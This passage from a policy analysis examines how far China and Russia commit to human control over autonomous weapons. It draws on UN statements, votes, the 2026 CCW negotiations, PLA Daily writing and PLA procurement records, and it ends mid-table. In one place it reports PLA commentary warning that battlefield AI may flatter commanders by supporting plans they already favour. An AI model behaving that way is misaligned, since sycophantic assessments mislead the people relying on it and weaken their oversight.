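Chinese officials' general statements go much further than the proposed ban. On 11 March 2026, defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to China Daily's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026). He also objected to giving algorithms the power to determine life and death. Taken literally, his statement would rule out the munition described above.

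The context makes the statement look less like a commitment. Jiang was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and that American forces had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. Most of his reply criticised such conduct. He did not say which weapons were "relevant", or what China's own People's Liberation Army (PLA) would have to do differently. PLA officers discuss that question in their own journals, which are better evidence of their intentions.

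The statement still gives other governments a public standard to quote if the PLA fields a weapon that nobody can stop. It also suggests that Beijing sees some advantage in presenting itself as the side that keeps people in charge. A government that wanted to prepare its public and its partners for unsupervised weapons would probably speak differently.

China has been less willing to sign texts that other states have drafted. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, Li Chijiang, a Foreign Ministry arms control official, explained China's idea of "human-centered" military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, but China and the United States both declined to join the summit's declaration.

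### Russia's position

Russia accepts that people must answer for the use of lethal force, but it rejects any international rule about how they should control it. Mako's *No New Rules Needed* (Lieber Institute, 2026) sets out this position. Russia argues that existing law already covers every autonomous weapon, including the rules that attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm, so there is no gap for a new treaty to fill. It calls standards such as "meaningful human control" inappropriate and treats the "forms and methods" of control as a matter for each state to decide.

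The Russian delegate repeated this in September 2026, at a meeting to prepare for the CCW's review conference, where the parties decide what to do next. According to an automatic, unofficial transcript on the United Nations' page for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he saw no "convincing arguments" for further restrictions or prohibitions. He called human control important for complying with the law and claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Russia bases that claim on their precision and their freedom from tiredness and stress.

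Russia is more specific than China about what control might involve. Its list includes fail-safe design, realistic testing, operator training, limits on a weapon's targets and on the area and duration of its use, and the ability to intervene or switch it off. Russia presents these as ways a state can exercise control, but doesn't say that a weapon must have any particular one of them. So it could describe the hypothetical munition as under human control because a commander had limited its area, time and targets. Unlike China, Russia names no weapon that it would ban.

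In an unusually direct statement at the UN in May 2023, a Russian diplomat acknowledged that many delegations put human control first, but said that "for the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different." *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, quotes his remarks. The statement is more informative than a promise because it brought Russia no goodwill.

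Russia's war crimes in Ukraine do not by themselves show that it wants to remove humans from control of its weapons, because a state can break the laws of war with a human in control. Mako points out that Russian operators have kept full control of drones guided by fibre-optic cable and have deliberately attacked civilians with them.

### The votes at the General Assembly

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its resolutions are not binding.

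| Year | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | For | Abstained | Against |
| 2024 | For | Not confirmed | Against |
| 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| 2026 | Against | Abstained | Against |

The resolutions have become more demanding. In 2025 the UN General Assembly asked the CCW's parties to finish their draft elements "with a view to future negotiations", and 156 states voted for this in the First Committee. The 2026 text called for negotiations. According to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, 163 states voted for it, nine abstained, and only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against.

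Russia's votes match its statements. A "no" vote shows that a state does not want to move towards an international rule, but it is weaker evidence of how that state will use its weapons. If a Western official treats Russia's vote as proof that Russia means to remove human control, the official has to explain why the American votes of 2025 and 2026 do not prove the same about the United States. That explanation would have to rest on evidence other than the votes, such as directives, procurement or conduct in war.

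China's abstentions are harder to interpret. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, quoted in the same report, calls China's position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China says it supports a treaty, and it would have given up little by voting for a non-binding resolution. Its abstentions in 2025 and 2026 fit its claim that conditions are not yet ripe, but they also suggest that it is in no hurry for conditions to change.

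### What the experts agreed in September 2026

On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted a report by consensus, with China and Russia taking part. The group had met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch. Its report contains elements of a possible future instrument, "without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether it would be binding. The elements describe autonomous weapons, confirm that existing law applies to them, call for control and human judgement to comply with that law, and list ways to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

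Whether a weapon fits the description depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. According to another United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained one difficult phrase on the last day. He distinguished between attack planners picking out a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, and giving the weapon a category and letting it decide which objects to attack. A weapon that chooses within a category falls under the description. The hypothetical munition therefore counts as an autonomous weapon, while a drone that uses terminal guidance against a tank its operator has already marked probably does not.

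China and Russia have thus joined other states in a description that covers far more weapons than China's five features do. But the description only establishes which weapons the text is about, and the GGE did not agree to ban them. The words "control and human judgement" also leave states a lot of room for interpretation. Turkey stated for the record that it did not read them as requiring constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, or as creating any legal standard beyond existing law. Turkey spoke only for itself, but Russia could probably say the same without contradicting its own position.

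An earlier draft was stronger. In a Reuters report from the final day, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Le Poidevin (2026) cited two diplomatic sources who said that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions to a text most countries supported. A senior diplomat told her that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Washington had also formally asked at least six governments for support. At the September preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had made "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, and Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human control in practice.

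RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft, and that one of their deletions was a requirement that a person check military targets identified by AI before a strike. If this is accurate, the two countries removed the provision closest to a rule that a human must stay in the loop. Neither this account nor Reuters attributes the deletions to China. Russia's part in them is evidence that it will not accept such a rule, but because the United States also took part, an American official can hardly use the episode to show that only rivals refuse limits.

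### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what should follow. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules. The United States wanted a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument.

At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia promised to work constructively towards a new mandate. On the first morning of the conference, it blocked the agenda by objecting to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. Its delegate meanwhile offered the conference's president Russia's "full, positive and constructive support". In this episode, Russia's blunt statement that it saw no need for new restrictions was a much better guide to its behaviour than its polite assurances.

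*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final night. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and he relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. According to him, most states backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday night the treaty's supporters gave up the word "protocol", and by about two in the morning they had proposed to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both terms had been removed by half past three.

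The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. Anews reported that the experts will also recommend its legal status, and that a binding protocol remains possible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the way to a binding agreement was still open. Russia, the United States or any other party can still block such an agreement.

Reports differ on who opposed a treaty. Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, named the United States, Russia and Israel. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians had deliberately obstructed the talks while the Americans had looked for a text everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's Romanian summary, *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. The same report says that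 South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany also preferred a non-binding agreement.

None of these accounts lists China among the opponents. The Guardian lists it with Iran, Ukraine, and European and NATO states as having expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one. This is thin evidence, because "openness" could mean very little and the list overlaps with the report's own list of states that preferred a non-binding text. France, which is on both lists, had said in September that the next mandate could be for negotiations but that it would also accept less.

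China's statement in September is the most reliable guide to its position, and it is cautious. The Chinese delegate welcomed the GGE's report, supported "continuous development of rules" and hoped that the conference would reach a "mutually acceptable mandate" by consensus. Unlike Austria, South Africa and Switzerland, China did not ask for treaty negotiations. The mandate agreed in November is consistent with everything the delegate said.

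The need for consensus also made it easy for China to sound favourable. Once Russia had refused to negotiate, Beijing could express openness to a protocol without having to show whether it would accept limits on its own weapons. China did not lead the opposition in November, but nothing in these reports shows that it would have agreed to strict rules if Russia and the United States had not objected.

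### Nuclear weapons

China's clearest commitment, and the only one that applies to a specific decision, concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Unlike the ban on weapons with all five features, this commitment covers something that a nuclear power might conceivably automate, for instance because it feared that an enemy's first strike would kill its leaders.

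The short statement does not cover conventional weapons, and it does not mention the software that detects an incoming attack or recommends a response. A president with ten minutes to decide may depend heavily on such software. He would still make the decision, but he might base it on a warning that no one had time to check. A year later, an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) proposed that the two governments work out how to implement and verify the commitment, so these details were still open. It also suggested extending the commitment to other nuclear powers, and noted that Britain and France had already made similar statements.

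Russia has made no known equivalent statement. It had an opportunity on 19 November 2026, when Vladimir Putin met Xi and President Donald Trump in Shenzhen. According to Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026), a summary from a Russian state outlet, the three countries declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and they promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks. The summary does not mention human control over the decision to launch. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) likewise reports general remarks about preventing nuclear war, but no pledge on automation. This omission is weak evidence of intent, since the three leaders may not have discussed the subject. Still, Western governments can ask Beijing to build on its existing statement, while they have no similar statement to cite in talks with Moscow.

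### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would begin talks on AI in general, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. The two countries announced the dialogue in September, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said by 11 November that it had begun.

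Weapons came up when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI. Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026) gives a fuller quotation, in which Bessent added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

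This sounds broader than the 2024 statement because it isn't confined to nuclear weapons. But being "involved" in a decision could mean approving each attack or only setting the mission hours beforehand. The second half applies only to "major" actions, and a drone's attack on a single lorry is presumably not one. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) treats the agreement as covering AI-assisted military decisions in general, which reads a lot into a remark from a television interview.

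The Chinese version is vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints this beside Bessent's version. The Chinese sentence doesn't mention the armed forces, and it would also apply to a civilian system that escaped its developers' control. It is uncertain what Beijing has accepted until it confirms the military part in its own words.

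The American delegation in Geneva told other states that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, but in the same week it resisted a binding treaty on such weapons. The American and Chinese governments may find it easier to agree with each other on a principle than on a text that experts could apply to particular weapons.

None of this shows that the dialogue between officials, as opposed to the leaders' meeting, has covered weapons. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted in May that no follow-on talks had taken place since the two leaders met in South Korea the previous October. It wanted experts from both countries to begin discussing AI in nuclear operations. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, an American and a Chinese author each suggest steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security.

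Another general statement about keeping humans involved would add little to what Xi has already said. An agreement requiring a person to check a computer's warning of attack before anyone prepares a launch would be better evidence, because each government would have to tell the other something about how its nuclear forces work.

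## Chinese military writing: how much control the PLA wants to keep

Intelligentized warfare is the PLA's term for war fought with AI throughout sensing, command and weapons. Chinese planners treat it as the last of three stages of modernization. Mechanization supplies modern weapons in large numbers, informatization links them and turns what they detect into data, and intelligentization uses AI to process the data, speed up decisions and automate some of the weapons. In 2017, Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up the third stage.

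Outsiders can't say exactly what that stage involves. Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, found that the PLA had not yet adopted a definition. Analysts also summarise Chinese writing on the subject in different ways, each of which fits some Chinese authors. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, describe a future battlefield dominated by AI and autonomy. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, describes "human-machine collaborative decision making", in which officers and AI complement each other.

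### What the publications are, and whom they bind

PLA Daily is the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs and through which the Communist Party commands the armed forces. Its readers are mostly serving personnel, though the public has been able to read it since 1987. Generals, brigade officers and professors at PLA universities write for its theory pages, and editors check that the articles agree with military and Party positions.

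The journals are mostly technical, with titles such as *Tactical Missile Technology*. They publish work by engineers and academics from the PLA, the defence industry and civilian universities. A typical article presents an algorithm for recognising targets or planning the paths of a drone swarm, and is unlikely to discuss who decides to fire. PLA academies also produce textbooks for officers. These are probably closer to doctrine than newspaper essays are, but the main studies of PLA writing on AI draw on newspapers and journals.

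None of this writing binds a commander as orders or operating rules would, and Bresnick (2024) reported in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that the PLA had released no official guidance on how AI fits into intelligentized warfare. Bassler and Noon call the theorists' work "not authoritative". PLA Daily carries more weight because everything in it is officially authorised. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, treats the newspaper's articles as evidence of the position the institution has committed itself to, which may differ from what officers privately believe.

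Lim, a political scientist in Japan, counted keywords in PLA Daily. Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), read journal articles for the obstacles their authors saw. Two other studies are similar. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), by Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, surveyed a year of PLA Daily's theory articles. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, drew on journals, news articles and officers' public statements.

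| Study | Material | Method | What it found about control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bresnick | 130 journal articles, 2020–2022 | Log of concerns in the 59 articles that discussed obstacles | Widespread distrust of current AI |
| Takagi | About 370 PLA Daily theory articles, 2023, of which 132 concerned AI | Reading | Hopes that AI will take over decisions, beside warnings about losing control |
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 articles, January 2024 to July 2025, including work from 16 journals | Reading, sometimes of abstracts only | Much on faster attacks, little on uncontrolled AI |
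| Lim | More than 145,000 PLA Daily articles, January 2018 to June 2026 | Keyword counts | Growing number of articles that give commanders the final decision |

### Machines that outpace people

The more ambitious authors want to shorten the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it. Major General Zeng Haiqing of the Henan Provincial Military District wrote in 2024 that intelligent combat systems could enable "instant kills". He described cheap drones and uncrewed vehicles that would divide the work among themselves and overwhelm the enemy's defences. That year, three researchers at the National University of Defense Technology predicted that clusters of unmanned systems would increasingly become the "main actors" in war.

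Gao Kai and Chen Liang, from an air defence brigade, gave a more detailed account in PLA Daily on 23 January 2025. They proposed an "order-dispatch" model, which works much like a taxi app. Software would take a constantly updated list of targets, compare the available weapons, assign each strike and end by "autonomously closing the kill chain". Commanders would not decide in advance which unit strikes what.

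This process may still have a human in the loop, though it sounds as if it doesn't. The Chinese sentence, which Wang and colleagues print in full, does not specify who puts targets on the list. An officer may choose each target and leave only the choice of weapon to the software, or the software may choose both. Gao and Chen call the software a decision-support system, which suggests they expected people to have some part in the process.

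Takagi found the boldest forecasts in the articles from 2023. Some writers expected AI to take over in three phases. First it would help commanders, for instance by finding similar battles in history. Then it would write reconnaissance, firing and operational plans from a commander's guidance. Finally it would run the whole process from planning to combat and dominate battlefield decisions.

The arguments for reaching that third phase are weak. One is that AI had outscored 90 per cent of candidates in the American bar exam and 99 per cent in a biology olympiad, so it might also surpass most commanders. But exams have set questions and no enemy trying to mislead the candidate. Another is that AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying human games, beat a predecessor that had studied them. But Go has fixed rules, and both players see the whole board. Some contributors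 to PLA Daily also had doubts, and thought learning at the pace of battle would require quantum computers.

PLA writing that supports AI also doesn't always support removing people. After the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, a PLA Daily commentary in April 2026 called AI a "core engine" of change in warfare and its rapid spread into combat "inevitable". But according to Liu, in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*, the commentary's priorities were mainly in situational awareness, such as early warning, tracking and predicting the enemy's intentions. The PLA could use AI for all of these tasks and still have officers approve every attack.

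### Commanders who keep the final decision

Other authors want people to plan and machines to execute. According to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps?*, PLA Daily set out this division of labour on 31 December 2024, with machines analysing data and suggesting actions, and commanders making the final decisions. It argued that AI can't reflect on its own actions or take responsibility for them, and that people can't see how an opaque model reached its answer.

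Lim's counts show that this is a standard position in the newspaper. Articles that gave the human commander final authority or responsibility rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Most of that increase came from growth in AI coverage overall, from 967 articles to 2,513, though their share of that coverage also rose, from 4.7 to 6.1 per cent. Still, the newspaper has kept the position through eight years of growing excitement about AI. Lim also found almost no support in it for replacing commanders with AI. This is hard to reconcile with Takagi's third phase, although a search for common phrases could miss a few speculative essays.

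Chinese military writers repeatedly cite the risk of deception as a reason for caution. Two warned in 2024 that AI might "change the nature of the fog of war" without removing it, because an enemy could feed the AI fake signals, maps and videos. The writers Bresnick studied worried about software trained on poor data. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, and its exercises lack the intensity of combat. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy also complained that the PLA still keeps some of its data on paper.

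A newer worry is AI that flatters its user. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that in June 2026 PLA Daily called the "dangers of AI sycophancy" a "severe threat". A commander who already favours a plan may get an assessment that supports it and leaves out the alternatives. This is the reverse of automation bias, in which the officer defers to the machine, but both make his approval a less reliable safeguard. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) report in *PLA Watch #18* that other PLA commentators feared a "Tacitus Trap", in which repeated errors destroy trust in AI-assisted decisions and weaken the commander's authority.

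The studies disagree about how much Chinese authors worry about losing control. Takagi found extensive discussion of weapons that escape their operators and of wars that escalate by accident. Most of the authors Bresnick cites feared that new technology would make pre-emptive strikes or arms races more likely. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of uncontrolled AI or escalation and suggested that these may be blind spots.

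The findings probably differ mostly because the samples do. Wang and colleagues relied heavily on engineering journals, whose authors have the job of making swarms work. Bresnick looked most closely at articles that discussed obstacles, which were 45 per cent of his collection, so he was bound to find worried authors. PLA Daily also printed a long article on uncontrollable AI in January 2025, in the middle of the period that Wang and colleagues studied. Chinese analysts outside the engineering journals have written about nuclear risks too. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan 2026) cites several who fear that AI will shorten the time for decisions, or that bad data will lead to a mistaken first strike.

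### What "final authority" leaves open

These two strands of writing conflict less than they seem to, because they often concern different decisions. Authors who insist on human command are mostly discussing plans, operations and responsibility for the result, while those who want autonomous swarms are mostly discussing what happens after a commander has given the order.

The loitering munition from the discussion of China's UN proposal hunts armoured vehicles without a radio link. The commander who launches it keeps the final decision in one sense, because he plans the attack, the machine executes it, and he is responsible for the outcome, but no person chooses the vehicle it hits.

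Lim's summary of PLA Daily's position is a little stricter, in that commanders may delegate limited autonomy but must keep the authority to intervene. That would rule out the munition, or at least require a radio link. It would allow a swarm to attack by itself while a human on the loop watches. Lim's method can't narrow this down further, because it counts an article the same way whether its author wanted a person to approve each shot or only to command the operation.

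*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, January 2025) comes closest to addressing who should decide to fire. Rong and Hu both belong to the National Defense University, which trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu held the rank of major general and designed the PLA's first large-scale computer war game. They ask whether the authority to fire can pass to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI on a par with human intelligence. They think AGI would be a much weaker deterrent without that authority, but that granting it would let machines decide who lives and dies. They call for "deep consideration" of whether people should be in or out of the loop, but give no answer. Near the end they write that AI "must remain subject to human control", without saying at which stage.

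This literature therefore gives little support to Ross Coffman's claim that China aims to replace humans with AI, at least in command. It doesn't settle whether the claim holds for individual attacks. An American planner could reasonably expect Chinese officers to decide when an operation starts and what it is for, while still preparing for Chinese drones that choose targets within it.

### Party control and doubts about officers

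Many analysts expect the Communist Party to insist on human decisions because it insists on controlling the army. They argue that the Party controls the PLA by appointing, watching, promoting and arresting people, and that it can't discipline software in the same way. They also argue that an unpredictable weapon might start or widen a war that Xi had not chosen. The PLA's habits fit this explanation. RAND's *How China Thinks About Command and Control* (2025) describes its traditional command as centralised, though it also discusses a possible shift towards letting subordinates decide more.

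This account of motive is mostly inference. When contributors to PLA Daily defend human command, they write about battlefields, commanders and responsibility. Lim found this operational language more than 20 times as often as the language of Party control. Wang and colleagues looked for work on "politically reliable" AI and found none, though they suggest the PLA may assume its systems will be reliable. Lim adds that operational arguments can serve a political purpose in the PLA, where the two are hard to separate. But the distrust of unpredictable systems is well documented, because Chinese authors state it themselves.

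In 2015, Robert Work hypothesized the opposite, that authoritarian leaders will automate because they distrust people. But a leader who distrusts both his officers and his software could either automate or keep humans in control, so Western governments can infer very little from his distrust.

The case for Work's conclusion starts with the PLA's complaints about its own officers. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy forces and handle surprises. The case also draws on the purges. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, which left only one of the six officers whom Xi had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022.

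Analysts can only infer whether Xi wants machines to make up for such officers. Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul suggested in Foreign Affairs in March 2026 that China's leaders may want AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. They drew on PLA purchase requests. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by the same three researchers, lists decision-support systems among those requests. Lim thinks Xi may be betting that AI can compensate in this way, contrary to his own military's stated position. He also notes that the reasons for removing Zhang and Liu remain uncertain.

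Even if the inference is right, it points first to software that advises people, which is very different from a drone that attacks without permission. Better software might let a general in Beijing make decisions that he would once have left to a brigade commander, which would satisfy both motives. The brigade commander's approval might then become a formality, particularly if he has seen his superiors disappear and doesn't want to be the officer who overruled the software.

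### What the PLA does not print

PLA Daily's coverage of false reporting shows how much the newspaper can leave out. Since 2018 it has published about 340 articles linking AI to data quality. It also writes openly about fabricated data, a term that appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. New disciplinary rules warn officers against "fabricated training results". Yet Lim found no article saying that frightened officers who exaggerate their units' readiness will corrupt the data that military AI learns from. Either nobody has noticed this problem, or the newspaper is not allowed to print criticism of the purges.

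Something similar could be happening with human control. Once Chinese diplomats and the defence ministry have promised that people will stay in charge, an officer who disagrees has good reason to keep quiet or write for a classified journal. Wang and colleagues suggest that restricted journals may carry the sensitive discussions, and Bresnick warns that censorship may skew his sample. The small number of articles that favour replacing commanders is therefore weaker evidence that few officers support the idea than it would be in a freer press, while an article that proposes more autonomy despite the official line is more informative.

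Some of the writing is also meant to address foreigners, or at least to criticize them. In February 2025 a PLA social media account attacked Google for loosening its limits on military AI and warned the United States against "opening Pandora's box". The post shows what the PLA wanted to say about America, but articles for a Chinese professional audience are better evidence of its own views. Bresnick thinks people writing for their colleagues are unlikely to mislead them deliberately. The reassurances in PLA Daily may also have a domestic purpose, since officers who read about intelligent machines every week will want to hear that they are still needed.

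Translation adds some uncertainty. One Chinese term can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", so an ordinary plan to spread useful software can look in English like a plan for superhuman machines. Rong and Hu avoid the problem by using the English letters AGI. Second-hand reports are riskier. The Week based its account of the December 2024 article on a South China Morning Post report, so its readers get the phrase about humans planning and AI executing through two news outlets.

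The widest gap is between essays and operating rules. Wang and colleagues found plenty of reports on AI in PLA warehouses and training. They found only concepts in PLA publications for faster combat decisions and cooperating swarms, with no evidence of practical use. The essays also don't explain what a missile battery should do when it loses contact with headquarters. The PLA might order the battery's crew to hold fire or let the software engage any target on a list. A general could defend either order in PLA Daily as leaving the final decision to a commander.

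## Procurement records and displayed weapons: what China is building

Procurement records are better evidence of what China is building than PLA officers' writings about intelligent swarms, because the PLA has to pay for what it orders. It publishes many of its tenders and contracts so that companies can bid, and researchers at Georgetown University's CSET have collected tens of thousands of these notices. China also shows weapons at parades, on television and at arms fairs. Both kinds of evidence show more about what Chinese weapons can do than about who will decide when they fire.

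### How researchers read PLA tenders

Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, separated notices that show demand from notices that show supply. Requirements, inquiries and calls for bids show what the PLA lacks, while a contract award names the winner and suggests that the PLA will receive the product. Their collection held 66,207 records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020.

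They searched 18,354 public equipment contracts for 14 terms, including "autonomous", "unmanned", "intelligent" and "algorithm", and found 523 matches. They discarded 180 as irrelevant. For example, the Chinese word for "learning" appears in contracts for military education as well as machine learning. The remaining 343 contracts made up 1.9 per cent of the total.

| Purpose | Contracts | Share of the 343 |
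|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | 35% |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 63 | 18% |
| Maintenance and logistics | 38 | 11% |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | 8% |
| Simulation and training | 22 | 6% |
| Command and control | 15 | 4% |
| Target recognition | 14 | 4% |
| Other | 41 | 12% |

Vehicles and target recognition together account for 39 per cent of the military AI contracts, but that figure does not measure the share for autonomous weapons. Most of the vehicle contracts concerned aircraft, and Fedasiuk and colleagues found it hard to tell remotely piloted aircraft from ones that fly themselves. Chinese defence engineers often use the words for "unmanned" and "autonomous" interchangeably. One of the contracts was for an "intelligent collision avoidance system", which does not affect who decides to fire.

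The target recognition contracts are more relevant to whether humans will stay in control, but they don't settle it either. Shandong Hie-Tech, which won a contract in June 2020 to supply the Chinese navy with drones and supporting equipment, advertises software that locks on to a vehicle inside a frame on the screen, follows it, and finds it again after it has passed behind cover. This is terminal guidance with a human in the loop if an operator places the frame, but the same program becomes part of an autonomous weapon system if other software places it. The advertisement doesn't rule out either use, and it is unclear whether the navy's order included the software.

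The few command and control projects described in enough detail to judge seemed intended to help people make decisions rather than replace them. But Fedasiuk and colleagues warn that the most significant projects of this kind are probably classified.

About a quarter of the notices in the collection were classified, 14,024 as confidential and 2,270 as secret. By the study's counts, about 12 per cent of contract awards were classified, compared with 52 per cent of the notices that stated requirements. The requirements notices would be the most useful to read, because they are where a buyer would specify what a weapon must do when it loses contact with its operator.

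The study's estimate of spending needs similar caution. Fedasiuk and colleagues think the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, which matches 1.9 per cent of its equipment budget of about $86 billion. They call this a minimum because the most expensive AI projects are likely to be secret. But the 1.9 per cent is a share of contracts, and AI's share of spending may be different. The public contracts ranged from toilet seats to finished combat drones, and the AI contracts that listed a price averaged only $240,000. If other contracts were larger on average, the true figure for public AI purchases would be lower.

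### What the PLA bought and asked for in 2023 and 2024

A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou 2025), covered a longer period and identified 2,857 AI-related contract awards from January 2023 to December 2024. The 2,090 awards that listed a price were worth $535.5 million in total, an average of about $256,000 each. Awards made between May and December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20 per cent (the study gives it as 16).

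Public AI buying was therefore growing, though still mostly through small contracts. The 343 contracts from 2020 are a poor baseline for measuring that growth, because the later researchers covered three times as many months and used language models as well as keywords to find relevant notices. Their data also leave out classified purchases, so they regard their total as an undercount.

State-owned companies and research institutions with defence ties made up 11 of the top 15 suppliers in the procurement records. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were firms that declared no state ownership, and two-thirds of those firms had been founded since 2010. Many also sell to civilian customers. Such companies need publicity, so they publish more for outsiders to read, but they also have more reason to exaggerate.

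Probasco and colleagues examined what the PLA asked for in the same two years, using more than 9,000 requests. Their account of targeting is the most useful part for judging human control. American forces divide targeting into six steps:

1. Find the target.
2. Fix its identity and location.
3. Track it.
4. Choose a weapon and the time to strike.
5. Engage it.
6. Assess the damage.

Most of the PLA's targeting requests concerned the first three steps, and a few concerned the last. One unit wanted software to recognise camouflaged soldiers, and others wanted to combine images from satellites, radar and video. If the PLA bought all of this, it could find targets much faster and still have an officer approve each strike.

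The PLA may be more interested in automating the fourth and fifth steps than this pattern suggests, because Probasco and colleagues left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to a later study. They had no classified documents, found no requests for major weapons, and did not count requests by task. They also withheld references to individual requests, and the requests are no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check the wording. A request also doesn't show that any company delivered a working product.

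Some requests suggest a move towards machines acting with less supervision. One was for a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for technology to help missiles tell targets from background clutter. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, describes a later notice in which the PLA requested a command system for an "unmanned cluster" that would use DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. None of the three descriptions specifies whether a person must approve an attack.

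Researchers outside the PLA are working on similar problems. According to BusinessWorld, Beihang University, which is known for military aviation research, filed a patent on using DeepSeek to improve a swarm's decisions against "low, slow, small" threats, meaning drones and light aircraft. This would resemble the automatic defences that Western forces already use if the target were a drone, but using it against a piloted aircraft would raise the usual questions about letting AI kill people.

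The clearest evidence of Chinese interest in attacks with little human supervision is in research rather than purchasing. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* summarises an article in The Diplomat about PLA-linked work on lethal autonomous swarms for fighting in cities, particularly in a war over Taiwan. This work supports the prediction that China will explore such weapons, but it is weaker evidence that China will field them, because armies fund plenty of research they never use.

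### Weapons on parade and on television

China made uncrewed systems a central part of its military parade in September 2025. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* lists ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and combat aircraft meant to fly alongside piloted jets. The article calls these aircraft "autonomous", but Kania (2020) pointed out in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* that appearance alone doesn't reveal how much a vehicle does by itself. Such an aircraft might take off, navigate and land without help while a pilot in the accompanying jet approves every missile launch.

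Swarms are a little easier to assess because their makers and state media have described how they work. Defaiya's *China Tests ‘Barrage Swarm’ Launcher of 48 Attack Drones* (2020) reported a test by CETC, a state-owned electronics group. Chinese state television (CCTV) has since publicised larger swarms. EurAsian Times (2026) describes a CCTV report on one called Atlas, and 3DTested's *China reveals 200-strong drone swarm* relays a CCTV interview with Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology.

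| System | What China showed | What state media or the makers claimed | What is known about approval before firing |
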